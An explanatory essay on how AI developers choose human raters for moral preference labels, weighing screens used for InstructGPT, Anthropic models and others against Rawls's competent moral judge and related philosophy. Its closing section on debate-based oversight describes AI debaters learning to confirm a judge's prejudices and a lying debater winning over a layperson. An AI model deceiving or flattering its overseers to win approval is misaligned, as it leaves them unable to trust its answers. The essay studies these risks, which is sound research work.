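# Choosing AI value raters by observable signs of good deliberation

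## What does it mean to choose AI raters by how well they deliberate?

Companies that build AI language models pay people to judge what the models write. These raters, also called annotators or labelers, read two or more answers to the same request and record which is better. The comparison may concern style, accuracy or a moral question, such as whether an answer would hurt someone or demean a group. A moral preference label is a person's recorded judgment that one AI output or action is morally better, worse or more harmful than another. Developers use these labels to train and test models.

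Raters often disagree, so a developer has to decide whose labels to use. It could recruit a cross-section of the public, or people who share the company's views. It could also choose people who show signs of good deliberation, such as knowledge of the subject or time to think it over. A deliberative criterion is an observable trait or circumstance that a developer takes as a sign that a person judges under good conditions.

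### How a label reaches the model

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. First, people rank outputs. Second, the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same output. Third, the developer uses these rankings to train a reward model that can score any possible output. Fourth, the developer tunes the language model towards outputs that score well. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but they depend on the same human choices.

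OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model that the company tuned to follow instructions, is a convenient case because its makers published the details. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, showed labelers between four and nine answers to a prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers yield 6 and nine yield 36. The reward model is a separate neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, r. The gap between two such numbers gives the predicted chance that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B:

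P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, a labeler is equally likely to prefer either one. An answer that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. In the last stage, the language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier version.

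Each label therefore affects the scores of answers that the rater never saw, and InstructGPT had only about 40 labelers. Disagreement among raters also tends to get lost in training. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers commonly train reward models to predict the majority's label, and the resulting single score doesn't show whether the vote was close.

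Only 1.1% of the prompts in the training set for InstructGPT's reward model asked for a moral judgment, and 6.9% had sensitive content. Labelers made moral judgments mostly on ordinary requests, when they marked whether an answer gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class. OpenAI had at first asked them whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because answering it took too much speculation about how people would eventually use the output. Judging harm usually requires a forecast as well as a value judgment, and a labeler with decent values can still get the forecast wrong.

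### What people still do in 2026

AI models now help compare responses. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, a long account of the values the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic said Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Coyne describes AI feedback as a major trend and cites early studies in which it performed about as well as human feedback, or better, at lower cost.

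Human labels are still in use, though. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The passage on these workers sets conditions on fair pay and safe workplaces for the platforms that supply them, but none on the quality of the workers' judgment.

The automated part also depends on people. People choose the principles, and Anthropic sought comments on its constitution from outside experts and expects to consult specialists in fields such as law, philosophy and theology on later versions. People also have to check that an automated judge reaches the verdicts that competent people would reach, which requires a set of human verdicts for comparison. If a developer fits the judge to the verdicts of a dozen people, it will probably overlook whatever they tend to overlook, across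 many more cases.

### Four things a developer can do with a criterion

Suppose five raters compare two replies to a woman who has discovered that a colleague is padding his expenses. Reply A urges her to report him at once, and reply B urges her to speak to him first. Raters 1, 2 and 3 prefer A and raters 4 and 5 prefer B, so the majority label is A. The developer thinks that some knowledge of employment law improves judgment here, and a short test shows that raters 3, 4 and 5 have it.

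| Operation | What the developer does | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting people | Keeps only raters 3, 4 and 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Filtering judgments | Keeps all five raters, but discards rater 1's answer to this pair because it took four seconds | 2 | 2 |
| Weighting people | Counts the votes of raters 3, 4 and 5 three times each | 5 | 6 |
| Improving conditions | Gives all five a page on the law and ten more minutes, after which rater 2 changes her mind | 2 | 3 |

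Weighting is a graded form of selection, since a weight of zero excludes a rater, so the word "selection" can cover both. Filtering applies to single answers, so rater 1 still counts on the next pair. Improving conditions excludes nobody, and it leads to label B because a rater changed their mind. It still isn't neutral, because whoever wrote the page on employment law decided what to include.

Published work does not always keep these operations separate. Ghafouri and colleagues speak of "filtering" annotators, but they remove people, which is selection in the sense used here. They dropped raters with highly inconsistent answers from two existing datasets. This flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The choice of raters can therefore change the labels a good deal, but this does not show that the new labels were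 better, because consistent raters can still be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may look perfectly stable while answering a different question from a rater who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

Their remedies also depend on the fault. They suggest excluding or downweighting responses when a rater has no real opinion, as when someone gives wildly different scores to routine greetings. If a rater is forming a view on the spot, they suggest asking a better-designed question and interpreting the answer cautiously. Two raters can therefore need different treatment even when their responses look equally erratic in the data.

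Coyne's example of weighting is jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022. Software models each rater in a dataset, and the developer decides which people or groups should determine the outcome and in what proportions. Coyne reads those proportions as a view about who ought to have a say, but the method doesn't require that reading. A developer could equally set the proportions by a test of knowledge.

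### How developers have chosen raters

To screen raters for InstructGPT, the researchers asked candidates to flag sensitive text, rank model outputs by quality, write replies to delicate prompts, and say for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The researchers scored the first two tasks by agreement with their own labels and graded the written replies from 1 to 7. They applied soft cutoffs of 75% agreement and a writing score of 6, then made the final choice subjectively. They included the self-assessment because they wanted a team that could recognise sensitive content across many groups but, for legal reasons, could not hire by demographic criteria.

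Apart from that last part, the screen mostly measures how closely raters resemble the researchers. The researchers were open about this, and Coyne quotes them as aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Some later accounts get this wrong. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that OpenAI screened for raters who agreed with each other, at a rate of 76%. The chosen labelers agreed with one another less often (72.6% of the time) than a second group from the same vendors who had taken no screening test (77.3%). The gap is small and could have several causes, but it doesn't support the idea that this sort of screen removes disagreement.

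Anthropic researchers tried something closer to a deliberative criterion in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) guessed that people who wrote well and drew the AI into more interesting discussions would also be better judges of which answers were helpful or harmful. They invited US-based workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, identified the roughly 20 most prolific, who had produced about 80% of the data, and assessed them mainly on the sophistication and variety of their dialogues. They did not select workers for agreeing with the researchers, and when they measured that agreement afterwards, it averaged only about 63%.

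The paper presents the link between good writing and good judgment as a conjecture, and the researchers relied on it partly because writing was easier to spot-check than labels. The low agreement figure does not refute the conjecture, since some disagreement would be expected whether the workers were better or worse judges than the researchers. Fluent English prose also goes with schooling and background, so the criterion may have selected for much besides judgment. The researchers also filtered individual judgments, keeping a comparison only when the worker had expressed more than the weakest available preference. That rule removes hesitant answers, including any from workers who hesitated because they saw both sides.

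Agreement is still the common standard for choosing raters. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, says labelers are usually screened by how well they agree with one another and with experts. A rater who notices a moral problem that the other raters miss will do badly on the first measure, and also on the second if the experts miss it too.

Some recent projects require much more of their raters. *D2VBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle everyday value dilemmas, required its annotators to hold a master's degree or higher, preferably in natural language processing or a related field. They also had to know diverse value systems and have "no obvious value biases". Candidates faced a review of their record, a closed-book theory test with a pass mark of 85 out of 100, and a trial on 50 samples that required a Cohen's kappa above 0.75 against a gold standard. Kappa measures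 agreement beyond chance. With two equally common labels, where chance alone gives 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.75 corresponds to matching the gold standard on 87.5% of items. Candidates then received training and took a second exam of the same kind, scored against experts' labels.

This process is demanding and does test knowledge, but none of its three stages measures value bias directly. The practical trial again tests agreement, this time on questions where the right answer is in dispute. A degree in language processing also has little obvious relevance to judging a family quarrel.

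Forum AI, a company co-launched by former TV news anchor Campbell Brown, comes closest to choosing people for how they deliberate. For a monthly fee, it evaluates how AI systems handle subjects such as geopolitics and mental health, and it also offers AI companies new training data. Its network had more than 500 domain experts, according to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025). It covers political and other sensitive questions rather than moral labels in general, but judging whether an answer treats a dispute fairly is at least closely related to moral labeling.

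Forum AI argues in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* that crowd raters can tell whether an answer is coherent, but the median rater lacks the background to tell whether an answer on the Iranian nuclear negotiations fairly represents the strongest competing arguments. It says experts can be partisan, but must be able to set aside their priors and frame opposing positions fairly, as a federal judge is expected to. Forum AI also wants bipartisan representation, but thinks pursuing "a perfectly balanced nose count" can undermine what matters more. It prefers a mix of professions, so that a former policymaker, an investigative journalist and an academic catch one another's mistakes.

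It is less clear how Forum AI establishes that someone can set aside their priors. The marks of expertise it names elsewhere are rigorous training, peer recognition and real-world impact. These are evidence of a distinguished career, but many distinguished people are fierce partisans. Forum AI also counts public reputation as a safeguard, on the grounds that experts with names to protect are harder to pressure. That is plausible, but a public figure also risks offending their audience with a verdict, which an anonymous rater does not.

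Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes a process in which selecting the experts is only the first step. Staff hold extended sessions with the experts, turn their reasoning into written criteria, have them apply the criteria to real model responses, and revise where they diverge. Automated judges then learn from both the verdicts and the reasoning. The experts are therefore both hand-picked and working under unusually good conditions. If their verdicts turned out to be better than a crowd's, the comparison could not show whether the people or the conditions were responsible. For the hardest calls, Forum AI turns to a bipartisan panel and its own leadership, which suggests that it still sees some value in how many people hold a view.

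### The five criteria

Five candidates recur in discussions of good judgment, and most of them have some ancestry in the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 portrait of the "competent moral judge":

- Subject knowledge: the rater knows the facts that bear on the case.
- Calibration: the rater's stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 80% of the answers they give at 80% confidence are correct.
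- Time to reflect: the rater can think before answering, and can think again.
- Exposure to opposing arguments: the rater has met the best case for the other side.
- Absence of stakes: the rater neither gains nor loses by the answer.

Of these five, only knowledge has a clear place in the screens above, and none of the screens tests calibration. A developer can also control some of the five more than others. Raters mostly arrive with their knowledge and calibration, though training can add to both. A developer can give anyone time and opposing arguments, so it is strange to reserve the work for people who have already had them. Whether a rater has a stake depends on both the person and the question. A landlord, for example, has a stake in a dispute about rent but not in one about animal testing.

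Choosing raters who meet a criterion over those who don't requires evidence that they judge moral questions better. Different labels are not enough, because they are easy to get, as the 18.6% of flipped verdicts shows. Even with evidence of better judgment, the people left out could reply that being worse at judging is no reason to lose their say. Coyne distinguishes between raters who supply evidence and raters who hold authority largely because that reply has some force.

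## What ideal of moral judgment do the criteria come from?

Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, introduced the competent moral judge while asking whether there is a reasonable method for deciding which of two conflicting interests should take priority. He thought that scientific knowledge counts as objective because people can reliably check it using inductive logic, and that morality would count as objective if it had a comparable method.

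He couldn't begin with moral principles, because those were what he hoped to find. He began with people instead, and proceeded in four steps:

1. Define a class of competent moral judges by their abilities and habits of mind.
2. From everything these people say about right and wrong, keep only their considered judgments, meaning those they reach under favourable conditions.
3. Look for an "explication", a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them to the same verdicts, case by case.
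4. Test the principles. Competent judges should come to accept them after open discussion, and nearly all of them should be satisfied with how the principles settle old disputes and new ones. Sometimes a principle should also convince judges that their own earlier verdict was wrong.

A considered judgment records which interest the judge prefers, given the facts, but not the judge's reasons, so it is much like a moral preference label. The reward model in RLHF also partly resembles an explication, since it is trained to reproduce people's verdicts. But Rawls wanted principles in ordinary language that an average competent person could understand and argue about, and a reward model outputs only a number. A developer who picks raters by deliberative criteria uses the first two steps of Rawls's procedure but omits the last, in which people can discover that their verdicts were mistaken.

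### Four marks and seven conditions

Rawls requires four traits of a competent judge: intelligence, knowledge, reasonableness and what he calls sympathetic knowledge. He assumes that ordinary people, as well as brilliant ones, have moral insight, so a judge "need not be more than normally intelligent". The judge needs to know only what an average intelligent person knows about the world and the usual consequences of common actions, plus the facts of the case.

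Reasonableness is more demanding. Reasonable people follow the evidence in deciding what to believe, look for reasons for and against each option, and will reconsider an opinion when someone offers new evidence or arguments. They also try to recognize and correct for their own prejudices, without assuming that prejudice will inevitably determine their judgment. Sympathetic knowledge is understanding what the competing interests mean to the people who have them.

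The seven conditions apply to the judgment rather than the person, so a competent judge can still make judgments that Rawls would reject. The table lists all eleven requirements beside the five criteria.

| What Rawls requires | Closest criterion | How the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| *Of the judge* | | |
| Normal intelligence | None | |
| Ordinary knowledge and the facts of the case | Subject knowledge | Rawls does not ask for expertise |
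| Reasonableness | Opposing arguments, and calibration in part | Rawls wants a lasting habit, not a single exposure |
| Sympathetic knowledge | None | |
| *Of the judgment* | | |
| No penalty for the verdict | Absence of stakes | Close match |
| No immediate personal gain | Absence of stakes | Close match |
| A real conflict, preferably a familiar one | Time to reflect, in part | Rawls relies on thinking that people have already done |
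| Careful inquiry and a fair hearing for all concerned | Subject knowledge, opposing arguments, time to reflect | Rawls wants to hear from the people involved |
| A feeling of certainty | None | Calibration concerns whether confidence is accurate |
| Stability across judges and times | None | Close to the agreement screens that developers use |
| No deliberate use of ethical principles | None | Raters who follow a written moral rubric would break this rule |

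Of the criteria, absence of stakes comes most clearly from Rawls, who rules out both fear and personal gain. Time to reflect has a weaker basis in his work, because he never asks for a minimum period of thought. He does expect an inquiry into the facts, though, and makes clear that by an "intuitive" judgment he doesn't mean an impulsive one.

Calibration hardly appears, and one of Rawls's conditions conflicts with it. A perfectly calibrated rater may be only 60% sure of an answer, and Rawls would discard her judgment because she doesn't feel certain of it. He thought it more useful to study judgments that seem correct to the people who make them than judgments that seem confused even to those people. The Anthropic researchers who dropped the weakest preferences from their data in 2022 followed a similar rule. Neither Rawls nor the researchers checked whether the confident judgments were better.

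The stability requirement causes the most trouble for labeling. A judgment counts as considered only if competent judges, at other times and in other places, have generally decided similar cases the same way. If a third of them decided one way, a third decided the other way and the rest didn't know, Rawls would count none of these as a considered judgment. The judgments of the five raters who split three to two over the padded expenses would fail this test, as would those of the three with legal knowledge, who split two to one, so the developer would have no label to use. Rawls would still keep the raters, though, unlike an agreement screen, which removes them for disagreeing.

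Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, objects that once near-unanimity is part of the definition, the procedure may justify "only, or mostly, what is widely accepted anyway". Rawls deliberately started with easier cases, excluding hypothetical ones and preferring those that weren't especially difficult, and hoped the resulting principles would then settle harder disputes. A developer choosing raters for contested questions is using Rawls's criteria where he expected them to give the least guidance.

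### The missing mark

None of the five criteria covers sympathetic knowledge, which Rawls tests for in three ways. First, the judge should have direct experience of as many of the interests at stake as possible. Because nobody can experience everything, the judge should also be able to imagine what an unfamiliar interest means to the people who share it, without measuring its worth by the judge's own preferences. Finally, the judge has to imagine all the interests in the case and weigh each as carefully as if it were their own.

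Suppose a man asks an AI model whether to move his mother, who has dementia, into a care home against her wishes. A rater comparing two replies may know the law on consent and the usual course of the disease. She may also be well calibrated, have had a week to think, have heard good arguments on both sides, and have nothing to gain. The rater could still have little idea what losing her home would mean to the mother, or what another year of broken nights would mean to the son. Rawls was right to separate this kind of understanding from factual knowledge, because a person can have plenty of either without the other.

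Imagination is harder to test for than experience. A developer can ask whether someone has cared for a relative, but a multiple-choice exam won't show how well they imagine other people's lives. The self-assessment in the InstructGPT screen came closest, but it relied on candidates' own reports. People with direct experience of an issue also tend to have a stake in it. Rawls can require both experience and disinterest because a judge can have past experience of an issue without having a stake in the particular decision. A woman who once cared for her own mother can meet both requirements.

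### Two safeguards against rigging the list

Rawls does not judge a person's competence by their verdicts or the principles they hold. He wants to argue that a principle is reasonable partly because competent judges already seem to follow it. If he had picked the judges for following it, the argument would be circular.

Several of the screens in use, including those for InstructGPT and D2VBench, break this rule because they test candidates for agreement with existing labels. Such screens may be a sensible way to get consistent work. But if the chosen raters later endorse the developer's view of a moral question, that is weak evidence for the view, because people who rejected it were less likely to be chosen. A test of employment law avoids this problem if its questions are about what the law is and not whether it is fair.

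The other safeguard concerns who can qualify. Rawls considered it a mark of ideology to claim "a monopoly of the knowledge of truth and justice" for a race, class or institutional group, and to define competence by traits with no known connection to gaining knowledge. He says he chose traits that people everywhere can have, at least to some degree. A criterion therefore has to help people find things out, and it can't be exclusive to one group.

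This does not require every group to pass at the same rate. Master's degrees aren't exclusive to any group, but a pool of people who hold one won't look much like the public. Rawls also defines intelligence as whatever intelligence tests are designed to measure, without asking whether the tests favour anyone, though he sets a low bar, which limits the effect of any bias. More broadly, Alican suspects that a procedure Rawls presented as objective keeps supporting Rawls's own liberal outlook. Alican would gladly defend the liberal principles on other grounds, but doubts that the procedure establishes them.

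In Rawls's 1951 account, a judge needs each mark only to "a certain requisite degree", and Rawls never proposes to rank the people who qualify or to give some of them more weight. He thinks people who know more are more likely to succeed in further inquiry, but his account gives no support to a search for the best moral judges. Anyone who wants to replace ordinary raters with an elite will need a different argument.

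He also offers no data. He says experience shows that people need these traits to come to know things, and that we want people who have them to decide cases where our own interests are at stake. Both claims are plausible, but the marks are still hypotheses about who judges well. Even if a trait is necessary for good judgment, it may not be enough.

### What became of the competent judge

Alican traces Rawls's later shift from competent judges to contractors in the "original position", who are central to *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, describes the original position as a thought experiment in which people select principles of justice without knowing what identities or advantages they will have. Rawls combined it with reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together.

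The fourth step of Rawls's 1951 procedure already let people correct some judgments by appeal to a principle. He noticed that people often blame others for traits they could not have changed even if they had wanted to. When reminded of the rule against doing so, many withdraw the judgment and keep the rule.

In 1951 Rawls relied partly on finding impartial people. His later original position instead achieves impartiality by removing the information that would let anyone favour themselves. That is closer to improving the conditions under which people judge than to selecting the people, although developers cannot make raters forget who they are.

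At least one AI project has drawn directly on the 1951 paper. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) cites it as part of the theoretical framework for Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments about everyday situations. Jiang and colleagues summarise Rawls's procedure as capturing patterns of human ethics by crowdsourcing the moral opinions of a wide variety of people. That summary omits his competence test. Rawls wanted many judges and many cases because he expected individual quirks to cancel out, but he first limited the pool to people who passed the test.

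*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to Delphi, objects that the average of people's moral judgments often reflects the majority or the status quo and is not inherently correct. It compares averaging judgments to "populism without democracy" because the method appeals to majorities but gives people no chance to take part or debate. Screening raters for competence would not fully answer these objections, because the average verdict of well-informed people can also be wrong, and the people screened out have even less chance to argue back.

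### Hume's critics and Habermas's conversation

Two centuries before Rawls, David Hume addressed a similar problem about art in *Of the Standard of Taste*. He concluded that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of "true judges", who combine strong sense and delicate sentiment with practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. Rawls's list includes neither practice nor delicacy, which is the ability to notice small details. Hume also thought that true judges were rare, while Rawls chose criteria that ordinary people could meet.

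Hume asks how anyone could tell such judges from pretenders. He answers that this is a question of fact, which people have to argue as best they can. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a cask of wine. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and people laugh at both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume adds that their palates would have been just as sensitive if nobody had emptied the cask, but they would have had more trouble convincing the bystanders. People who claim to be unusually good judges of moral questions have the same trouble convincing others.

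He was less careful about who lacked taste. He wrote that crude painting would fill "the mind of a peasant or Indian" with the highest admiration. His stated reason was inexperience, since such people had no chance to compare better work, but he still attributed the defect to a class and a people, which Rawls's second safeguard is meant to prevent.

Hume also allows for disagreement in which nobody is at fault. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard ranks those preferences. Hume is much less tolerant of differences over morals, but some disputes among raters may be like these differences in literary preference, especially when the choice is between a gentle reply and a blunt one. Better judges wouldn't settle those disputes.

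The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described an ideal discussion instead of an ideal person. As Estlund (2006) summarises it in *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation*, everyone affected, or someone standing in for them, has an equal say, and prejudice, dishonesty and differences in wealth or power don't distort the result. On his view, a law is legitimate if people could have agreed on it unanimously in such a discussion. These conditions aren't personal traits, so they give a developer little reason to pick one rater over another.

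Habermas's conditions also give people with a stake a larger part than Rawls's do. Rawls lets them state their side but not supply the verdict if they stand to gain from it, while in Habermas's discussion nothing passes without their agreement. Estlund values the ideal discussion as a way of reaching correct answers. *The ideal and reality of epistemic proceduralism* argues that he wrongly attributes this instrumental view to Habermas, so Habermas's conditions may not be signs of accurate judgment.

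### Does a partial match to the ideal help?

Rawls's competent judge has all four marks. Few real raters will, and a developer may manage to select for only one or two. Each extra mark may not bring a rater closer to the ideal verdict. Economists have known since 1956 that meeting more of the conditions for an ideal outcome does not always bring the result closer to it.

That year Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the general theorem of the second best. The theorem, as Wiens (2015) explains it in *Assessing Ideal Theories*, is that if one condition of an optimal outcome can't be met, the best outcome still available does not necessarily meet as many of the other conditions as possible. He gives the example of an economy with three goods. Apples sell for $3 a pound and bananas for $1, which is what they cost to produce. A monopoly sells coconuts for $3 that cost only $1.50 to produce.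 Buyers will therefore trade one coconut for a pound of apples, although the economy could produce two coconuts for the cost of those apples, so people get too few coconuts. The theorem shows that if the monopoly is there to stay, keeping the prices of apples and bananas in line with their costs isn't necessarily the best policy. A tax on apples, for instance, might do some good by pushing buyers towards coconuts.

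Wiens argues in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* that the theorem of second best applies far beyond economics. Nobody has shown that moral judgment has the mathematical structure the theorem requires, so here it is better treated as a warning than as a proof. But an invented case shows how the same problem could arise with raters.

Suppose a tenant asks an AI model whether her landlord was wrong to keep her deposit. There are ten equally weighty points to consider, six in her favour and four in his, so she is in the right. Four of the points are obvious from her message, and three of these favour her. The other six depend on tenancy law and the details of the contract, and three favour each side. One rater is impartial, while another, who lets out flats himself, gives every point in the tenant's favour half its proper weight.

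| Rater | Knows only the obvious points (tenant : landlord) | Knows all ten points (tenant : landlord) |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 3 : 1, correct | 6 : 4, correct |
| Biased towards landlords | 1.5 : 1, correct | 3 : 4, wrong |

In this example, knowledge makes the biased rater's judgment worse, because he counts three of the new points in full and halves the other three. A developer who selected on legal knowledge alone would prefer him to an equally biased rater who knew less, and would get a worse label. But knowledge would help him if the obvious points split two against two and the hidden ones five to one for the tenant. Learning the law would then move him from the wrong answer (1 to 2 against the tenant) to the right one (3.5 to 3 for the tenant).

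Estlund uses the idea of the second best to reject the view, which he attributes to the philosopher Joshua Cohen, that real institutions should mirror an ideal deliberation as far as possible. When one side in a public dispute is already using money or power to get its way, opponents who stick to polite argument leave the distortion in place. Estlund would let them respond with some power of their own, within limits. The debate would then look even less like the ideal, but it might reach a result closer to that of an ideal discussion. On this view, people should use the ideal to find out what has gone wrong, even though the remedy may look nothing like the ideal.

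For the deposit case, the equivalent would be to add a rater with the opposite bias. If she knows all ten points but gives the landlord's points half weight, her count is 6 to 2. Adding the two biased counts gives 9 to 6, the same ratio as the correct 6 to 4. However, an ordinary preference label records only which reply a rater prefers, so the two raters' labels would cancel out and leave a tie. The remedy works only if raters report how strongly they prefer a reply and the two biases are about equal.

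Estlund makes an exception for formal settings such as legislatures. He thinks these can come closer to the ideal, and that strict rules do less harm there because people can speak more freely elsewhere. A labeling project is arguably such a setting, since the developer controls the task, the information, the time and the pay. This is a stronger reason to bring the conditions of judgment closer to the ideal than to select people for their character, which the developer does not control in the same way.

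One reply to the second-best objection is that some conditions may help no matter what else is missing. Wiens claims only that a step towards an ideal may not be an improvement, and that nobody can know in advance whether it will be. In the table above, the impartial rater is right at both levels of knowledge, while the value of knowledge depends on whether the rater is impartial. Impartiality is still not guaranteed to help, because a rater who had overlooked most of the tenant's case might reach the right answer through a bias towards tenants. But that would be luck, and over many cases a bias unrelated to what the rater has missed should do more harm than good.

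A developer can therefore reasonably adopt a single condition if evidence shows that it helps even raters who lack the others. Where two conditions depend on each other, the developer should require both or test them together. For knowledge and impartiality, that means comparing informed and uninformed raters, both with and without a stake in the question. A study that tested knowledge only among disinterested people could find that it improves their labels, even if it makes partisans' labels worse.

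## How can a criterion be tested when moral questions have no answer key?

To learn whether legal knowledge improves labels on disputes like the one over the tenant's deposit, a developer would have to compare how accurately people with and without that knowledge label them. Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, an independent record of the correct answers. Weather forecasters get one every day when they see whether it rained. No such record exists for whether a son should move his mother into a care home against her wishes, and a developer that had one wouldn't need raters.

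Philosophers call this the credentials problem. People who need a moral expert can't tell whether the expert's answers are right, since anyone who could tell wouldn't need the expert. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues that a moral expert must have unusual moral knowledge and must also give other people grounds for trusting it. Someone could have the knowledge without giving such grounds, so a pool of raters may contain excellent judges whom the developer can't recognise.

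The philosopher Sarah McGrath made a similar argument in 2008. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman 2014) quotes her as saying that there is no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy" on who gets moral questions right. She added that philosophers have examined moral issues thoroughly without agreeing. She allowed that moral experts might exist, but thought nobody was in a position to identify them.

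Treating all raters as equally good judges is also a strong assumption, as Sherman points out. If everyone's moral judgment is equally credible, then anyone who disagrees with a large majority is probably wrong. Sherman tentatively thinks there is nothing inherently wrong with human cloning, but a large majority of Americans in a 2014 Gallup poll thought it was wrong. If he considered each person's judgment as credible as his own, he would have to reverse his view and become highly confident in the new one. A developer relies on much the same assumption when it treats the majority label of an unscreened crowd as evidence of what is right.

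### Looking for sources of error

One reply to the credentials problem is that a developer can often check what goes into a judgment without checking the verdict. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives two examples in which relying on someone else seems sensible. A man who wants his donation to save as many lives as possible asks a friend in the non-profit sector which charity does that. A teacher annoyed with a disruptive student asks a colleague what grade the student's paper deserves. In both, the two people agree on moral principles, and the adviser is better informed or less biased. It would be much stranger for a man to slap a colleague at a seminar and defend himself by saying an adviser had told him it was permissible.

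A developer can check whether someone knows about charities, or has a grudge, without settling any moral question. Most of the five criteria can be checked this way. But the developer also needs a reason to think that better information or less bias leads to better moral verdicts.

Sherman reports that McGrath later accepted one such reason, agreeing in 2011 that abolitionists had good grounds for thinking that money from the slave trade had distorted their opponents' moral judgment. No independent check showed this, but financial interests distort people's views on many other subjects, so it was reasonable to expect the same here. Sherman concludes that people can have reason to think someone is likely to be mistaken even if they can't identify any moral experts. This makes it easier to defend excluding a rater with an obvious conflict of interest than ranking everyone else and keeping the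 top fifth.

Inferences from other subjects can still go wrong. In the deposit case, learning more law led the landlord-friendly rater to a worse answer, although knowledge usually helps people answer questions.

A developer could also write a short answer key for easy moral questions and drop raters who fail it. Cholbi thinks nearly everyone knows, for example, that there is a presumption against deceiving or harming people and in favour of keeping promises. Most people would pass, though, so their scores wouldn't show who is better at the hard cases.

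One proposal in the philosophical literature is to look at what happens to people who take a supposed expert's advice. If the son follows a rater's advice and both he and his mother are better off a year later, that is some evidence the rater judged well. But a developer rarely learns what happened afterward, and doing the right thing sometimes leaves a person worse off.

### The search for superjudges

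Irving and Askell faced this problem in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) while working on a training method called debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The systems learn to win, so they learn to be honest only if honesty persuades the judge. Irving and Askell were encouraged by superforecasters, amateurs who are unusually good at predicting world events, and hoped that researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges".

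Irving and Askell suspected that debate amplifies whatever strengths or weaknesses a judge already has. Suppose a judge is prejudiced but willing to adjust when someone exposes the prejudice. Debaters then learn to expose it, because doing so defeats arguments that rely on it. If the judge instead likes having the prejudice confirmed, debaters learn to confirm it. Debate might therefore work only for judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell called this threshold an intuition, and warned that it might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall short.

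Irving and Askell suggested that researchers might identify good judges by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, of people given more time to think, or of known experts. Ideally, a developer could use such a filter to choose judges without an answer key, but researchers would need a key at least once to test whether the filter works. Irving and Askell did not assume that good filters exist, and they warned that any filter needs careful scrutiny because it could bias the choice of judges. For example, if the experts used for comparison mostly share one political outlook, the filter will favour raters who share it too, even if politics is not one of its criteria.

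An informal trial shows another way to misjudge a judge. Two people debated a question in theoretical computer science, and a layperson present believed the debater who was lying. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never realised this. In a second debate, on a different question, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest debater. Filtering judges by the first debate might have removed a capable one because the format was poor.

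Later experiments have found that judges do differ in accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people judged debates between human debaters and were right 84% of the time. The top half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time, and the two best were right in all 36 of their combined debates. If every judge had an 84% chance of being right on every debate, a pair chosen in advance would get all 36 right only about 0.2% of the time. But these two were singled out afterwards for their results, so luck is a more likely explanation than that figure suggests. They may also have had easier debates. A developer looking for exceptionally accurate judges would have to choose them on one batch of questions and score them on another.

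Selecting judges by agreement has not removed these differences. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used 21 human judges chosen for agreeing with one another and explaining their answers well, but they still varied in accuracy and calibration. They varied more when they heard from a single adviser than when two debaters argued, so the choice of judge mattered more with a single adviser, mainly because results varied so widely when that adviser argued for the wrong answer.

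There is also a little evidence for some of the signs a developer might look for. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, and were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate. Judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75.0% of the time, but only 27.6% of judgments met that threshold. The threshold filters answers, so it doesn't identify better raters. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), which used detective stories, participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the rest. A developer could look for attention to evidence in raters' written reasons, although few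 moral disputes depend on physical evidence.

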